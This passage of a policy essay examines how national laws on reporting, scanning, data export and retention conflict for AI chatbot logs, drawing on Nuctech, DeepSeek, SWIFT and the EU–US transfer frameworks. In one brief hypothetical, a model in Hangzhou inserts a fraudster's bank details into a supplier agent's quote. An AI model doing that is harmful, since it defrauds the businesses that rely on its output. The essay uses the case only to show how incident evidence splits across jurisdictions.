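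Article 18 covers services that store information for users at their request, so it probably applies to the same parts of ChatGPT as the e-Evidence Regulation, mainly saved histories and uploaded files. The duty applies only to what the company becomes aware of, and another article of the Act forbids member states to impose a general duty to monitor users. A provider could therefore reduce its reporting duties by monitoring users less, but it would also miss more breaches of its own rules.

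Suppose the Munich user tells a chatbot about plans to attack a local school. If the Dublin subsidiary holds the log, it can send the conversation to German police. If the US parent holds it and the Stored Communications Act applies, European law requires the company to give Germany all the relevant information, but American law appears to let it send the text only to an American agency. The company could send the user's name to Germany and the text to the FBI. This would avoid a true conflict if the FBI quickly forwarded the text to Germany, but the company can't guarantee that it will.

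Canada's federal privacy law resembles the American approach. It lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but the company must then promptly tell the person concerned in writing, which could alert someone planning an attack. A separate provision, which doesn't require this notice, lets a company report information to the authorities on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a past, current or imminent crime. Neither provision requires a report. Canada's government proposed wider rules for online harms in Bill C-63 in 2024, but the bill was aimed mainly at social media and lapsed in January 2025.

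The lawsuits in California could create a duty without any new legislation. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. But OpenAI is not a therapist, and American courts are usually reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's crimes. The plaintiffs' best evidence is that OpenAI's staff reviewed this particular account and discussed calling the police. If the plaintiffs win, providers will have a strong financial reason to report too much, since a missed attack could cost them far more than a false alarm.

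### Child-abuse material: a duty to report and a ban on scanning

National laws conflict more sharply over child sexual abuse material. The United States can fine the largest providers up to $850,000 for a first failure to report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and up to $1 million for later failures. The center passes the reports to police around the world. OpenAI made about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025.

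The duty to report child-abuse material covers the two types of service defined in the Stored Communications Act. If higher courts decide that ChatGPT is neither, that duty could cease to apply to OpenAI, along with the restrictions on disclosing conversations. OpenAI would presumably keep reporting, but Congress would need to amend the law to require it.

Many companies search for child sexual abuse material voluntarily. They compare images with databases of known material or use classifiers to find new images. In the EU, the ePrivacy Directive forbids intercepting or monitoring private communications without the users' consent, unless legislation allows it. In December 2020 that rule began to cover webmail and messaging apps as well as traditional telephone companies. Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU, and over the next 18 weeks the US National Center for Missing & Exploited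 Children counted 58% fewer reports concerning the EU.

The EU responded in 2021 with a temporary exemption that lets these services voluntarily scan for child abuse under certain conditions. In 2024 it extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. Unless a later extension is in force, the ordinary ban has applied again since then, and companies need another legal basis to scan private messages in Europe.

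| Rule | What it does | Services it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US emergency exception | Permits disclosure to American authorities | Electronic communication and remote computing services; disputed for chatbots |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Requires reports of suspected threats to life or safety | Hosting services, probably including saved chatbot histories |
| Canada's federal privacy law | Permits disclosure | Most private companies, including chatbot providers |
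| US child-abuse reporting law | Requires reports of material the provider knows about | The same two types as the US emergency exception |
| EU ePrivacy rules | Forbid scanning without consent or an exemption | Email and messaging between people; probably not a private chat with an AI |

The last row is especially important for AI companies. The European definition of a messaging service involves an exchange between people who choose the recipients, and someone who prompts a chatbot is not writing to another person. The GDPR is therefore the main law that applies to scanning prompts for abuse material, and a provider can argue under it that it has a legitimate interest in detecting serious crime. This could change if the provider lets several people talk to each other in the same conversation, as ChatGPT's group chats do, or puts its assistant inside a messaging app.

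Even a messaging service can obey both the American duty and the European ban by not scanning messages in Europe, because the US duty applies only to material the company knows about. If a recipient in Munich reports an abusive image, the company has learned of it without scanning. It must then report the image in the United States, and Article 18 may require it to tell German police as well. The two laws' aims still conflict, because American law relies on companies choosing to scan, which European law prohibits unless an exemption applies.

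Retention periods can create a small true conflict. Under the European exemption, a company may keep the data for no more than 12 months after it identifies the suspected abuse. American law requires the company to keep the data for at least one year after it submits the report. If the company finds an image on 1 March and reports it on 3 March, European law requires deletion two days before American law allows it. The company could avoid this by reporting the image on the day it finds it, and legislators could fix it by counting both periods from the same date.

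Child-protection groups argue that every month without scanning harms victims, and the fall in reports after December 2020 supports their argument. But not every report identifies a crime. Irish police confirmed abuse material in only about a fifth of the roughly 4,200 referrals they received from the National Center in 2020, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. In 2021 Google reported a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's groin for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account.

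Matching images against known material produces far fewer of these mistakes than using a classifier to judge new images, so the case for allowing matching is stronger. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law that could have forced companies to search for both known and new material, and for adults grooming children. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a weaker version that would drop compulsory scanning and make the voluntary exemption permanent.

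## Bans on sending records abroad, and services split by country

National law may forbid a company to send a log abroad, even to warn foreign police or answer a foreign regulator. China restricts such exports mainly to protect its sovereignty. The United States does so to keep Americans' data away from rival governments, and the EU does so to protect the people the data describe.

### What the main rules forbid

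Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. The English text in China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) sets no deadline for that approval and makes no exception for harmless data. The rule also binds multinationals with operations in China, according to Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021). Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law repeats the ban for personal information. If a breach of Article 36 has serious consequences, the authorities can fine the company up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and revoke its licence.

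Different rules govern exports to anyone else, such as a parent company or a customer. Since March 2024, most companies have needed a government security assessment only if they export "important data", the personal information of more than a million people in a year, or sensitive information, such as health details, about more than 10,000. Smaller exports usually need a standard contract or a certificate, and the smallest need neither. Information that a company collected abroad and processed in China is exempt if the company added no Chinese personal information or important data. A Chinese provider could therefore send a Munich user's log to its German office without an assessment, but it would still need approval to give the same log to a German regulator.

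In April 2026 China's State Council went further and issued regulations against "improper" foreign jurisdiction. Once the justice ministry declares a foreign measure improper, nobody may carry it out or help others do so. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* notes that the regulations do not list any improper measures, so companies have to wait for the ministry to name them. Anyone who violates a prohibition order may face fines and restrictions on trade and data exports, and Chinese companies can sue people who harm them by complying with the foreign measure.

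The regulations allow exemptions, but only Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for them, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*. A German subsidiary might have to persuade its Chinese parent to apply.

The ministry has used this power at least twice, both times against EU investigations into foreign subsidies. In May it forbade cooperation with an investigation of Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. In August it did the same for the investigation of the online retailer JD.com, after the EU demanded information from banks in China, according to Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026). On 30 November three US government bodies warned businesses about some of China's new laws. China's commerce ministry replied that the laws were defensive and targeted no particular country,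 according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026).

The American rule, 28 CFR Part 202, covers commercial deals involving six "countries of concern" or people and companies linked to them. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) created the rule, which took effect in April 2025. National Law Review's *The DOJ’s Bulk Sensitive Data Rule* (2025) lists the six countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

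The rule sets a separate volume threshold for each type of data, including more than 10,000 Americans within 12 months for health data and more than 1,000 devices for precise location. A popular chatbot would pass the health threshold quickly because many people ask about their symptoms. Removing names does not exempt the data, since the rule also counts pseudonymised and encrypted data.

A US provider with logs of this kind may not sell them to a Chinese company. It may hire a Chinese contractor to work on them, but only under security requirements designed to keep the contractor from reading data about identifiable people. Employment and investment agreements face similar restrictions. An order from a Chinese court or regulator does not obviously fit any of these commercial categories, so a US provider might struggle to use the rule to refuse such an order.

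The GDPR allows personal data to be sent out of the European Economic Area only if the transfer does not undermine the protection the data have in Europe. The European Commission can declare that a country protects data adequately, but it has not done so for China. So a company sending logs there normally needs a contract with approved safeguards, and it must check that Chinese law will not defeat them. The GDPR makes a few narrow exceptions, such as the one for legal claims.

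Under the GDPR, opening data remotely from another country can count as a transfer even if no file moves. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data remotely and the company had not shown that the data were adequately protected there.

| Rule | What it restricts | How a company can proceed |
|---|---|---|
| China, Article 36 and Article 41 | Giving data stored in China to foreign courts, police or regulators | Get official approval |
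| China, export rules | Sending important data or large amounts of personal information to anyone abroad | Pass an assessment, or use a standard contract or certificate for smaller amounts |
| China, 2026 regulations | Helping with a foreign measure that the justice ministry has declared improper | Get an exemption |
| US, 28 CFR Part 202 | Commercial deals that give countries of concern access to bulk sensitive data | For some deals, meet security requirements |
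| EU, GDPR | Sending personal data outside the European Economic Area | Rely on an adequacy decision, approved safeguards or a narrow exception |

### When Europe asks for records kept in China

Suppose a Chinese company offers a chatbot in Europe through a subsidiary in Munich, and the chatbot gives several users dangerous medical advice. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, asks for those conversations and for the safety tests the company ran before release, both of which are on servers in Hangzhou.

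The Nuctech dispute is the closest precedent. In April 2024 Commission officials inspected the company's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries and asked for several employees' mailboxes. The subsidiaries said the emails were on their parent's servers in China and that Chinese law, including Articles 36 and 41, prevented disclosure. They asked the EU General Court to suspend the demand.

In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the president of the EU General Court refused to intervene. The subsidiaries had not explained why they could not open the emails from laptops in Europe, shown that they had asked the Chinese authorities for permission, or proposed another way of supplying the information. The president added that companies could otherwise frustrate EU investigations by storing their data outside the EU. According to MLex (2025), the EU's highest court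 also refused to intervene in March 2025.

The Munich subsidiary would therefore have a poor case for withholding the conversations if its support staff can open them. It would have a better case for withholding the test records, which probably belong to developers in Hangzhou and which staff in Munich may not have access to. The AI Office could still ask the parent company directly. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to answer such a request. The fine would be hard to collect, though, if the parent had few assets in Europe.

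The provider should first ask the Chinese authorities for approval. A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* infers from the Nuctech ruling that a company can resist a demand only if China has refused its request for permission. That may be too generous to companies, because the court's president held that the demand's validity depended on EU law, not Chinese law. A refusal would prove that the conflict is real, but it might not excuse the company.

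The provider could meanwhile offer to repeat its safety tests in Germany on the same model version. This would create new records outside China and might count as the kind of alternative Nuctech failed to suggest. But new tests would show only how the model behaves. If the AI Office wants to know whether the company found the medical errors before release and ignored them, it needs the original records.

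If China's justice ministry then forbids cooperation with the AI Office, a company faces a true conflict unless the ministry grants an exemption. Nuctech is now in this situation because the ministry's order forbids any organisation or individual to help with the EU's measures. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* reads the order as covering the company's lawyers and technicians too. Mei (2026) argues in *China’s Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU’s Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* that neither EU nor Chinese law accepts compulsion by the other side as an excuse.

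An order like this might carry more weight in the United States. Under the *Aérospatiale* test, a ministry's decision about one named investigation is much better evidence of a state's interests than a broad blocking rule that nobody enforces. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation also takes foreign law into account, but only in criminal cases, so it would not cover the AI Office's request.

Nuctech told judges in April 2026 that it had handed over data "under duress" despite the risk of breaking Chinese law (Crofts, 2026, *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid*). The Chinese ban came a month later, so it could affect further requests but not data already disclosed. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* describes the investigation and the main court case as still open, and no final ruling appears to have followed.

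When companies do refuse to provide records, the Commission often assumes the worst. In an investigation of Chinese paper makers around 2010, banks withheld loan records on confidentiality grounds. The Commission used higher interest rates from elsewhere as a benchmark and concluded that the loans were heavily subsidised. This works reasonably well for subsidies because the Commission only needs a figure for the subsidy. A safety regulator could likewise treat missing tests as inadequate tests and restrict the chatbot. But it would not know why the chatbot gave bad medical advice, and neither would other companies whose models might have the same fault.

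### Italy's order against DeepSeek

European regulators have already dealt with a Chinese AI provider that did not cooperate. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot to ask which personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China, according to datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*. The Garante also asked how they trained the model and what they told users. The companies had 20 days to reply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority requested DeepSeek to provide information*.

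The companies behind DeepSeek replied within two days that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante (2025) called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory". On 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

DeepSeek's argument was weak, because the GDPR also covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU. According to Romano, the Garante based its order on defects in the privacy policy, the storage of data in China and the lack of an EU representative. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidance, a user who types a prompt directly into a foreign service does not make a "transfer" in the legal sense. That may explain why the Garante treated storage in China as a breach of data security rules. Berlin's regulator took a different view in June 2025, when it reported the app to Apple and Google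 for unlawful transfers to China.

D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* describes the Italian order as definitive, meaning it has no expiry date, and the Garante does not appear to have lifted it. Such a ban need not be permanent in practice. South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek in February 2025, and the app returned that April after the company revised its privacy policy.

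The Italian order could do little about logs already in China. If the Garante wanted copies for its investigation, DeepSeek would probably need approval under Articles 36 and 41 to send them. DeepSeek's open-weight models also remained available after the order, though the Garante can demand logs from any Italian company that runs one.

### Separate storage and partial withdrawal

Many companies try to avoid these conflicts by storing each country's data locally. By late 2025, OpenAI offered eligible business customers storage in about ten countries and regions, including India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Such offers usually cover data at rest, so a prompt may still be sent abroad for processing unless the contract covers that too. An engineer in another country may also be able to open the stored copy.

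In 2018 Apple moved mainland Chinese users' iCloud data and its encryption keys to a service run by Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. US law would have stopped Apple from giving the contents of these accounts directly to Chinese police. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Apple got around this by making the Chinese company the legal owner of the data, so that police could make their demands to that company instead. Apple said that it had never compromised its users' security.

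The arrangement resolved the conflict for Apple by removing a legal protection from its Chinese users. An AI provider could copy the arrangement by licensing a model to a local operator that keeps all the logs. The provider would then have few records for investigating complaints that the model had caused harm in that country.

Companies can also move their equipment out of a country. VPN companies including ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India because of its 2022 rules on keeping customer details. ExpressVPN continued to offer Indian internet addresses through servers in Singapore and Britain, so its customers lost very little.

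Indian officials had said that the rules also covered foreign companies serving Indian users, so it was unclear whether removing the servers ended the legal duty, though it left India with less to seize. The government still had influence over the app stores, and in January 2025 Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores after an official demand. A chatbot provider without local servers would be just as exposed to having its app removed.

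In its dispute with Britain, Apple withdrew only one feature, Advanced Data Protection. The feature encrypts iCloud backups with keys that exist only on users' devices, so Apple cannot read them even with a valid warrant, as The Record explains. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to access encrypted backups. A court filing later confirmed that the order covered users anywhere in the world, according to a timeline in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

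In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain rather than build the access, and said that existing users would have to turn it off, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. British users went back to ordinary backups, which Apple has the keys to and can decrypt in response to a warrant. This gave Britain much of the access it wanted to its own residents' data, but it did not satisfy the order, which also covered Americans and Germans.

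The British government issued another order in the second half of 2025 (Computer Weekly, *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*). CyberInsider, citing the Financial Times, reports that the order is understood to cover only customers in Britain. Apple filed a second legal challenge in July 2026, after its first ended. On 4 August, Liberty (2026) announced that the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance, had notified it and another campaign group of the new case.

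American pressure also favors treating users differently by country. On 21 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to 13 technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon. He warned that weakening Americans' encryption or censoring them to satisfy a foreign government could break the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC named two British laws and the EU's Digital Services Act as sources of foreign pressure. Ferguson expected foreign governments to exploit companies' preference for simple, uniform policies, according to TechRadar's *FTC calls on big tech to resist UK and EU demands*.

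Ridgway, Simon and colleagues (2025) advise in *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* that applying policies made for foreign laws to US users could be risky. The FTC chair's letters are a warning, not a new rule, and do not discuss how long companies keep logs, but the same reasoning could apply. If a provider promises Americans that it deletes chats after 30 days, then keeps everyone's chats for 180 days because India requires it and one global setting is cheaper, the FTC could call the promise deceptive. The provider could avoid this by applying the longer period only in India, or by changing what it tells Americans.

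### What separate storage cannot solve

Storing data locally can satisfy a law that requires it to stay in the country, but does not prevent the company's home state from demanding it. Under the CLOUD Act, a US court can demand German logs that a US provider keeps in Frankfurt, if the company can retrieve them. The Nuctech ruling applies similar reasoning in the other direction.

To change this, the company would have to give up access to the data as well as move it. It could let customers hold the only encryption keys, or hand the service to an independent local operator. Either choice makes it harder for the provider's safety team to notice misuse or investigate a failure. Governments that press for local control may accept that, especially if they trust the local operator more than a foreign company.

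Separate storage also divides the evidence of a fault that affects users everywhere. Suppose a chatbot gives a lethal drug dose in one of every 5 million conversations, and an update raises this to one in 2 million. The provider stores its logs in five regions, each with 10 million conversations a week. These are invented figures:

| | Lethal answers expected at the old rate | Lethal answers after the update |
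|---|---|---|
| One region | 2 | 5 |
| All five regions | 10 | 25 |

An investigator who sees only one region can't be confident that anything has changed. If errors occur independently, a region that averages two errors a week will have five or more in about one week in 19 by chance. With five such regions, at least one will have a week like this almost a quarter of the time, so a regulator that reacted every time would raise many false alarms. Across all five regions, the average is ten errors a week, and 25 or more would occur by chance in only about one week in 21,000. An investigator who saw that total would be almost certain that the error rate had risen.

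The regions could detect this particular fault by exchanging weekly totals, which contain no personal data, but finding the cause is harder. The lethal answers might all follow questions that mention a certain brand of medicine, or that users typed in two languages. Someone would probably have to read the 25 conversations together to notice the pattern, and the export rules restrict those records.

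AI agents make the problem worse because one incident can leave records in several countries. Suppose a German company's agent, hosted in Frankfurt, asks a supplier's agent in Singapore for a quote. The supplier's agent uses a model in Hangzhou, which inserts a fraudster's bank details into the quote, and the German company pays the fraudster. The Frankfurt log shows the payment, the Singapore log shows the message with the false details, and only the Hangzhou log shows the input the model received before producing them. German police would need Chinese approval to get the Hangzhou log. If the operators in Frankfurt and Singapore delete their logs after 30 days and nobody has ordered them to keep the records longer, a Chinese decision on day 40 would come too late to compare all three.

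## Agreements that let records cross borders

German police who want the Hangzhou log must wait for Chinese officials to decide on that one request. Governments can avoid such delays by agreeing in advance which records may cross the border and on what terms. Apart from the executive agreements for police data, the longest experience with such agreements comes from three disputes between the EU and the United States, over bank payments, airline passengers and commercial data. None began with AI, but in each dispute Americans wanted large collections of records about Europeans that European law forbade exporting without adequate protection.

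### Bank payment messages

SWIFT, a Belgian company owned by banks, carries the messages that banks send each other about payments. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT to hand over messages under its Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, which aimed to trace terrorists' money. SWIFT kept identical copies of its messages in Europe and the United States, so the Treasury could get records of European payments without asking anyone in Europe. American newspapers revealed the program in June 2006. In September, Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken data protection law, but it closed the case two years later.

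SWIFT then split its data storage into separate American and European zones from 1 January 2010, so the Treasury needed the EU's cooperation to get messages stored only in Europe. European governments had already signed an interim agreement, but the European Parliament rejected it in February 2010 because it did not sufficiently protect Europeans' privacy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2011). Parliament approved a revised version in July. It took effect on 1 August, after seven months in which the Treasury had no agreement covering the European zone. Parliament would have had much less bargaining power if SWIFT had kept a full copy of the data in the United States.

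The revised agreement works as follows:

1. About once a month, the Treasury writes a request that names the types of message and the regions it wants, and explains the terrorist threats that make them necessary.
2. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks that the request is as narrow as possible. If Europol approves it, SWIFT must send the data.
3. A Treasury analyst who wants to search the data must first record why the target seems to have a link to terrorism.
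4. Overseers, some appointed by SWIFT and one by the European Commission, can question or block the search.
5. The Treasury deletes any data that no search has extracted within five years of receiving it.

The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) covers the three years to November 2021. Europol received 33 requests, spent about two days on each and never had to ask for more information. Treasury analysts ran 29,807 searches. Overseers questioned 697 of them and blocked 114, or about one in 260, for being too broad. The four overseers said they had checked every search, which is plausible because together they had roughly 40 to check per working day.

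The joint review team tested far less, examining 20 searches. It found no breach, but some details remained classified. If one search in ten had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would still have had about a 12% chance of containing no breach. Europeans therefore have to rely mainly on the overseers' daily checks.

Europol's check is weaker than the overseers'. SWIFT sends whole categories of messages, nearly all of them about people under no suspicion, and the Treasury keeps the volume secret, arguing that detailed figures would show terrorists which kinds of payment to avoid. Europol also has an interest in approving the requests, because it receives almost half of the leads from the searches. It had approved every request by 2011, when its own data protection supervisors complained that the requests were too abstract to check properly.

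The five-year limit does not apply to messages that a search has extracted, even those an analyst looks at for a few seconds and then closes. The EU team received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes these, although the Treasury was working on software to return them to the five-year pool. In September 2020 the Treasury discovered that it had accidentally kept a copy of some older data while moving its storage. It deleted the copy a week later in front of auditors, who confirmed that no backups remained.

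By the time of the review, nobody had filed a claim for redress in the United States. That may mean the program harmed few people, but people also have a hard time complaining about a search they don't know about. Someone who asks can learn whether the Treasury respected their rights, but not whether it held their data.

European police meanwhile came to depend on the program. Their search requests to the Treasury rose from about 2.5 a month in the first six months reviewed (15 requests) to 14 a month in the three years to November 2021 (508 requests). The later requests produced 47,845 leads. According to an opinion article in The Hill, more than 40% of all searches in an earlier 35-month period were made at the request of Europol or EU member states.

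This shared benefit probably helped the agreement survive its worst crisis. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), suggested that the NSA was tapping SWIFT directly. Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the European Commission accepted American assurances and kept it in place. The agreement appears to remain in force, and no EU court seems to have ruled on whether it respects fundamental rights.

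### Airline passenger records

In November 2001 Congress required airlines flying to the United States to give American customs officers their passenger records. These can include a traveller's route, contact details, payment method and companions, and sometimes a meal request that may suggest the traveller's religion. European law forbade airlines to export the records without adequate protection. Unless it gave up its flights to the United States, an airline risked American fines and the loss of its landing rights if it withheld the records, or penalties in Europe if it handed them over.

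The two sides signed an agreement in May 2004. The European Parliament challenged it, and in May 2006 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the decisions behind it because the EU had used internal-market laws to approve transfers that served public security. The Court did not rule on Parliament's privacy complaint, and it left the arrangement in effect until the end of September so that the governments could negotiate a replacement.

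They signed an interim agreement in October 2006 and a longer one in 2007. The current agreement, which took effect in 2012, allows the United States to use the records against terrorism and serious cross-border crime. American officials must mask passengers' names after six months but may keep the records for up to 15 years.

The EU's Court of Justice first examined the privacy question in a case about a similar agreement, which the EU and Canada signed in 2014. The European Parliament asked for the Court's opinion before voting on the agreement. In July 2017 the Court said in Opinion 1/15 that the EU could not conclude the agreement in its existing form, although it considered the systematic transfer and use of all passengers' data permissible "in essence", according to the Court's *The Court declares that the agreement envisaged between the European Union* (2017). This was the Court's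 first ruling on whether a draft treaty was compatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, as Verfassungsblog's *Data Protection, Data Transfers, and International Agreements* (2017) points out.

The Court set different rules for each stage of a journey. Before arrival, Canada could check everyone's data, because border officers cannot know in advance who is dangerous. During the stay, officials could use the data again only if new circumstances justified it and, normally, a court or independent body had approved. After passengers left, Canada could keep their data only if there was objective evidence that they might pose a risk of terrorism or serious crime. The draft would have let Canada keep everyone's data for five years. The Court also objected to the draft's loose rules on sensitive data and on passing records to other countries.

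A retention rule for AI logs could follow the same pattern. A provider might keep everyone's logs for a few weeks after releasing a new model version, when nobody knows which conversations will reveal a fault, and then only those connected to a suspected failure.

The EU and Canada signed a revised agreement in 2024, seven years after the ruling. In 2022 the Court of Justice read similar limits into the EU's own passenger-data directive. The EU's agreement with the United States lets passenger data be kept much longer than the Canadian draft did. This supports the complaint in *European Court Opinion* (2016), by EDRi, an association of digital rights groups, that the EU's other passenger-data arrangements were even more questionable. *Avoiding the Next Transatlantic Security Crisis* (2021), published by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned of a looming clash over the American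 agreement and its consequences for airline security.

No such clash appears to have reached the Court. The Court gives an opinion on a draft treaty only if a member state or an EU institution asks for one, and nobody asked about the American agreement before Parliament approved it in 2012. So the agreement's survival is poor evidence that it would pass the test that the Canadian draft failed.

### Commercial transfers

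The rules on commercial transfers cover AI logs directly. When a provider's Dublin subsidiary lets its American parent store the Munich user's conversation in Virginia, it transfers personal data out of the EU. The easiest legal basis for this transfer is an adequacy decision by the European Commission.

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so in 2000 the Commission accepted a substitute called Safe Harbour. American companies promised to follow privacy principles, and the FTC could punish those that broke their promises. But US national security law took priority over the principles. In 2013, Snowden's documents showed that the NSA was obtaining data from companies including Facebook. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, asked Ireland's regulator to stop Facebook's Dublin subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. The regulator refused because the Commission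 had approved Safe Harbour.

The case reached the Court of Justice, which annulled Safe Harbour in October 2015 in a judgment now known as *Schrems I*. The Court held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violated the essence of the right to privacy. It added that Europeans had no legal remedy in the United States to see or correct their data.

The Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbour in 2016. It added written American assurances, annual reviews and an ombudsperson in the State Department who would handle complaints about surveillance. The Court annulled it in July 2020 in *Schrems II* because American surveillance programs still weren't limited to what was strictly necessary and the ombudsperson could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. The Court also noted that the ombudsperson had no special protection from dismissal.

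Companies could still rely on contracts with approved safeguards, known as standard contractual clauses, if American law did not override those safeguards. But these contracts, including Facebook's, could not bind the NSA. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for transfers made under such clauses and gave it five months to suspend the transfers. In July, before that deadline, the Commission adopted a third adequacy decision, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework.

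The Framework relies on President Biden's 2022 executive order, which requires American intelligence agencies to collect data only as far as is necessary and proportionate. A European can complain through their national regulator, first to an official in the US intelligence service and then to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions bind the agencies. As with SWIFT data, the person never learns whether the agencies collected their records. The Commission reviews the Framework regularly, and five representatives of the European Data Protection Board joined its first review in Washington in July 2024, according to EDPB (2024).

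Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who sits on the board of the French data protection authority, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Framework. He argued that the review court was not independent and that US agencies collected data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025 (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). The General Court found enough guarantees of the review court's independence and held that judicial review after collection could suffice. It assessed US law as it stood when the Commission adopted the Framework in 2023.

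Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) lists the United States among the other parties. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, considered the Framework politically fragile even after Latombe's first challenge failed. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reported that the appeal was still pending in November 2026, when more than 3,700 organisations were using the Framework.

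On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court held that the president may remove FTC commissioners without cause. The European Commission's decision to approve the Framework had mentioned the commissioners' protection against dismissal. In a letter titled *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, Talus (2026), chair of the European Data Protection Board, asked the European Commission to assess the ruling's effect. She described independent supervision as "one of the key elements" of an adequate system.

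noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) goes further. noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, argues that the EU's treaties make independent supervision compulsory, so the Commission must withdraw the Framework. American and European officials reply that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. Duball also quotes a Commission official who says the ruling "is chiefly related to the commercial side" and not to government access.

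The disagreement is over whether independence is essential or one factor among several. EU law requires "essentially equivalent" protection, not identical institutions, which gives the Commission some leeway. But in *Schrems II* the Court was concerned about how the ombudsperson could be dismissed, which suggests that it would take the American ruling seriously. The review court could be more vulnerable than the FTC, because it belongs to the executive branch and a president can change the order that protects it.

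Latombe's appeal may not settle this. The Court of Justice hears appeals only on points of law, and the General Court had assessed the situation as it stood in 2023. A challenge based on *Slaughter* would probably need a new case, and Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting one. If the Framework were struck down, the Dublin subsidiary could still send the Munich log to Virginia under standard contractual clauses, but it would have to show that American surveillance law did not undermine the protections in those clauses.

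### Which terms survived

Courts have not tested all these agreements equally:

| Agreement | Purpose of government access | Check before data leave | Who hears complaints | EU court rulings on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT, 2010 | Terrorism and its financing | Europol reviews each request | Regulators, the Treasury and courts | None known |
| US passenger records, 2012 | Terrorism and serious cross-border crime | Fixed list of data, no review of individual transfers | US agencies and courts | None known |
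| Canadian passenger records, 2014 draft | Terrorism and serious cross-border crime | Fixed list of data, no review of individual transfers | Canadian authorities and courts | Rejected in 2017 |
| Safe Harbour, 2000 | National security, without adequate limits | None | Nobody, for surveillance | Annulled in 2015 |
| Privacy Shield, 2016 | National security, with limits the Court found too weak | None | State Department ombudsperson | Annulled in 2020 |
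| Data Privacy Framework, 2023 | National security, if necessary and proportionate | None | Data Protection Review Court | Upheld in 2025, appeal pending |

The EU-US agreements on SWIFT data and passenger records both limit what the data can be used for and how long they can be kept, offer some form of redress and provide for joint reviews. The SWIFT agreement also requires an outside check before the data leave Europe. The EU is seeking similar protections in current talks about giving US border officials access to European fingerprint databases. *Negotiating an EU-US biometric information-sharing agreement* (Propp, 2026) lists limits on bulk collection, human oversight of automated decisions and reciprocal access to American databases among the EU's aims.

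The EU's Court of Justice has mainly objected to access without strict limits, data kept longer than justified, and complaint bodies that lack independence or binding powers. It struck down the Privacy Shield despite regular reviews, because reviewers could only report that a remedy was missing. It also rejected the Canadian draft, which had a narrow purpose and a time limit but would have kept data on passengers after the reason for collecting it had gone. The 2004 passenger agreement failed for the more technical reason that the EU had approved it under the wrong law.

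Negotiators can draw a fairly clear list of mistakes to avoid from these rulings, but the rulings are less useful for judging whether the SWIFT agreement would survive a court challenge. The agreement has a narrow purpose and its overseers can block searches, but it still sends huge numbers of innocent people's payment records abroad. It may have lasted because both sides wanted the investigative leads and nobody brought a suitable case against it.

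### The critics' reply

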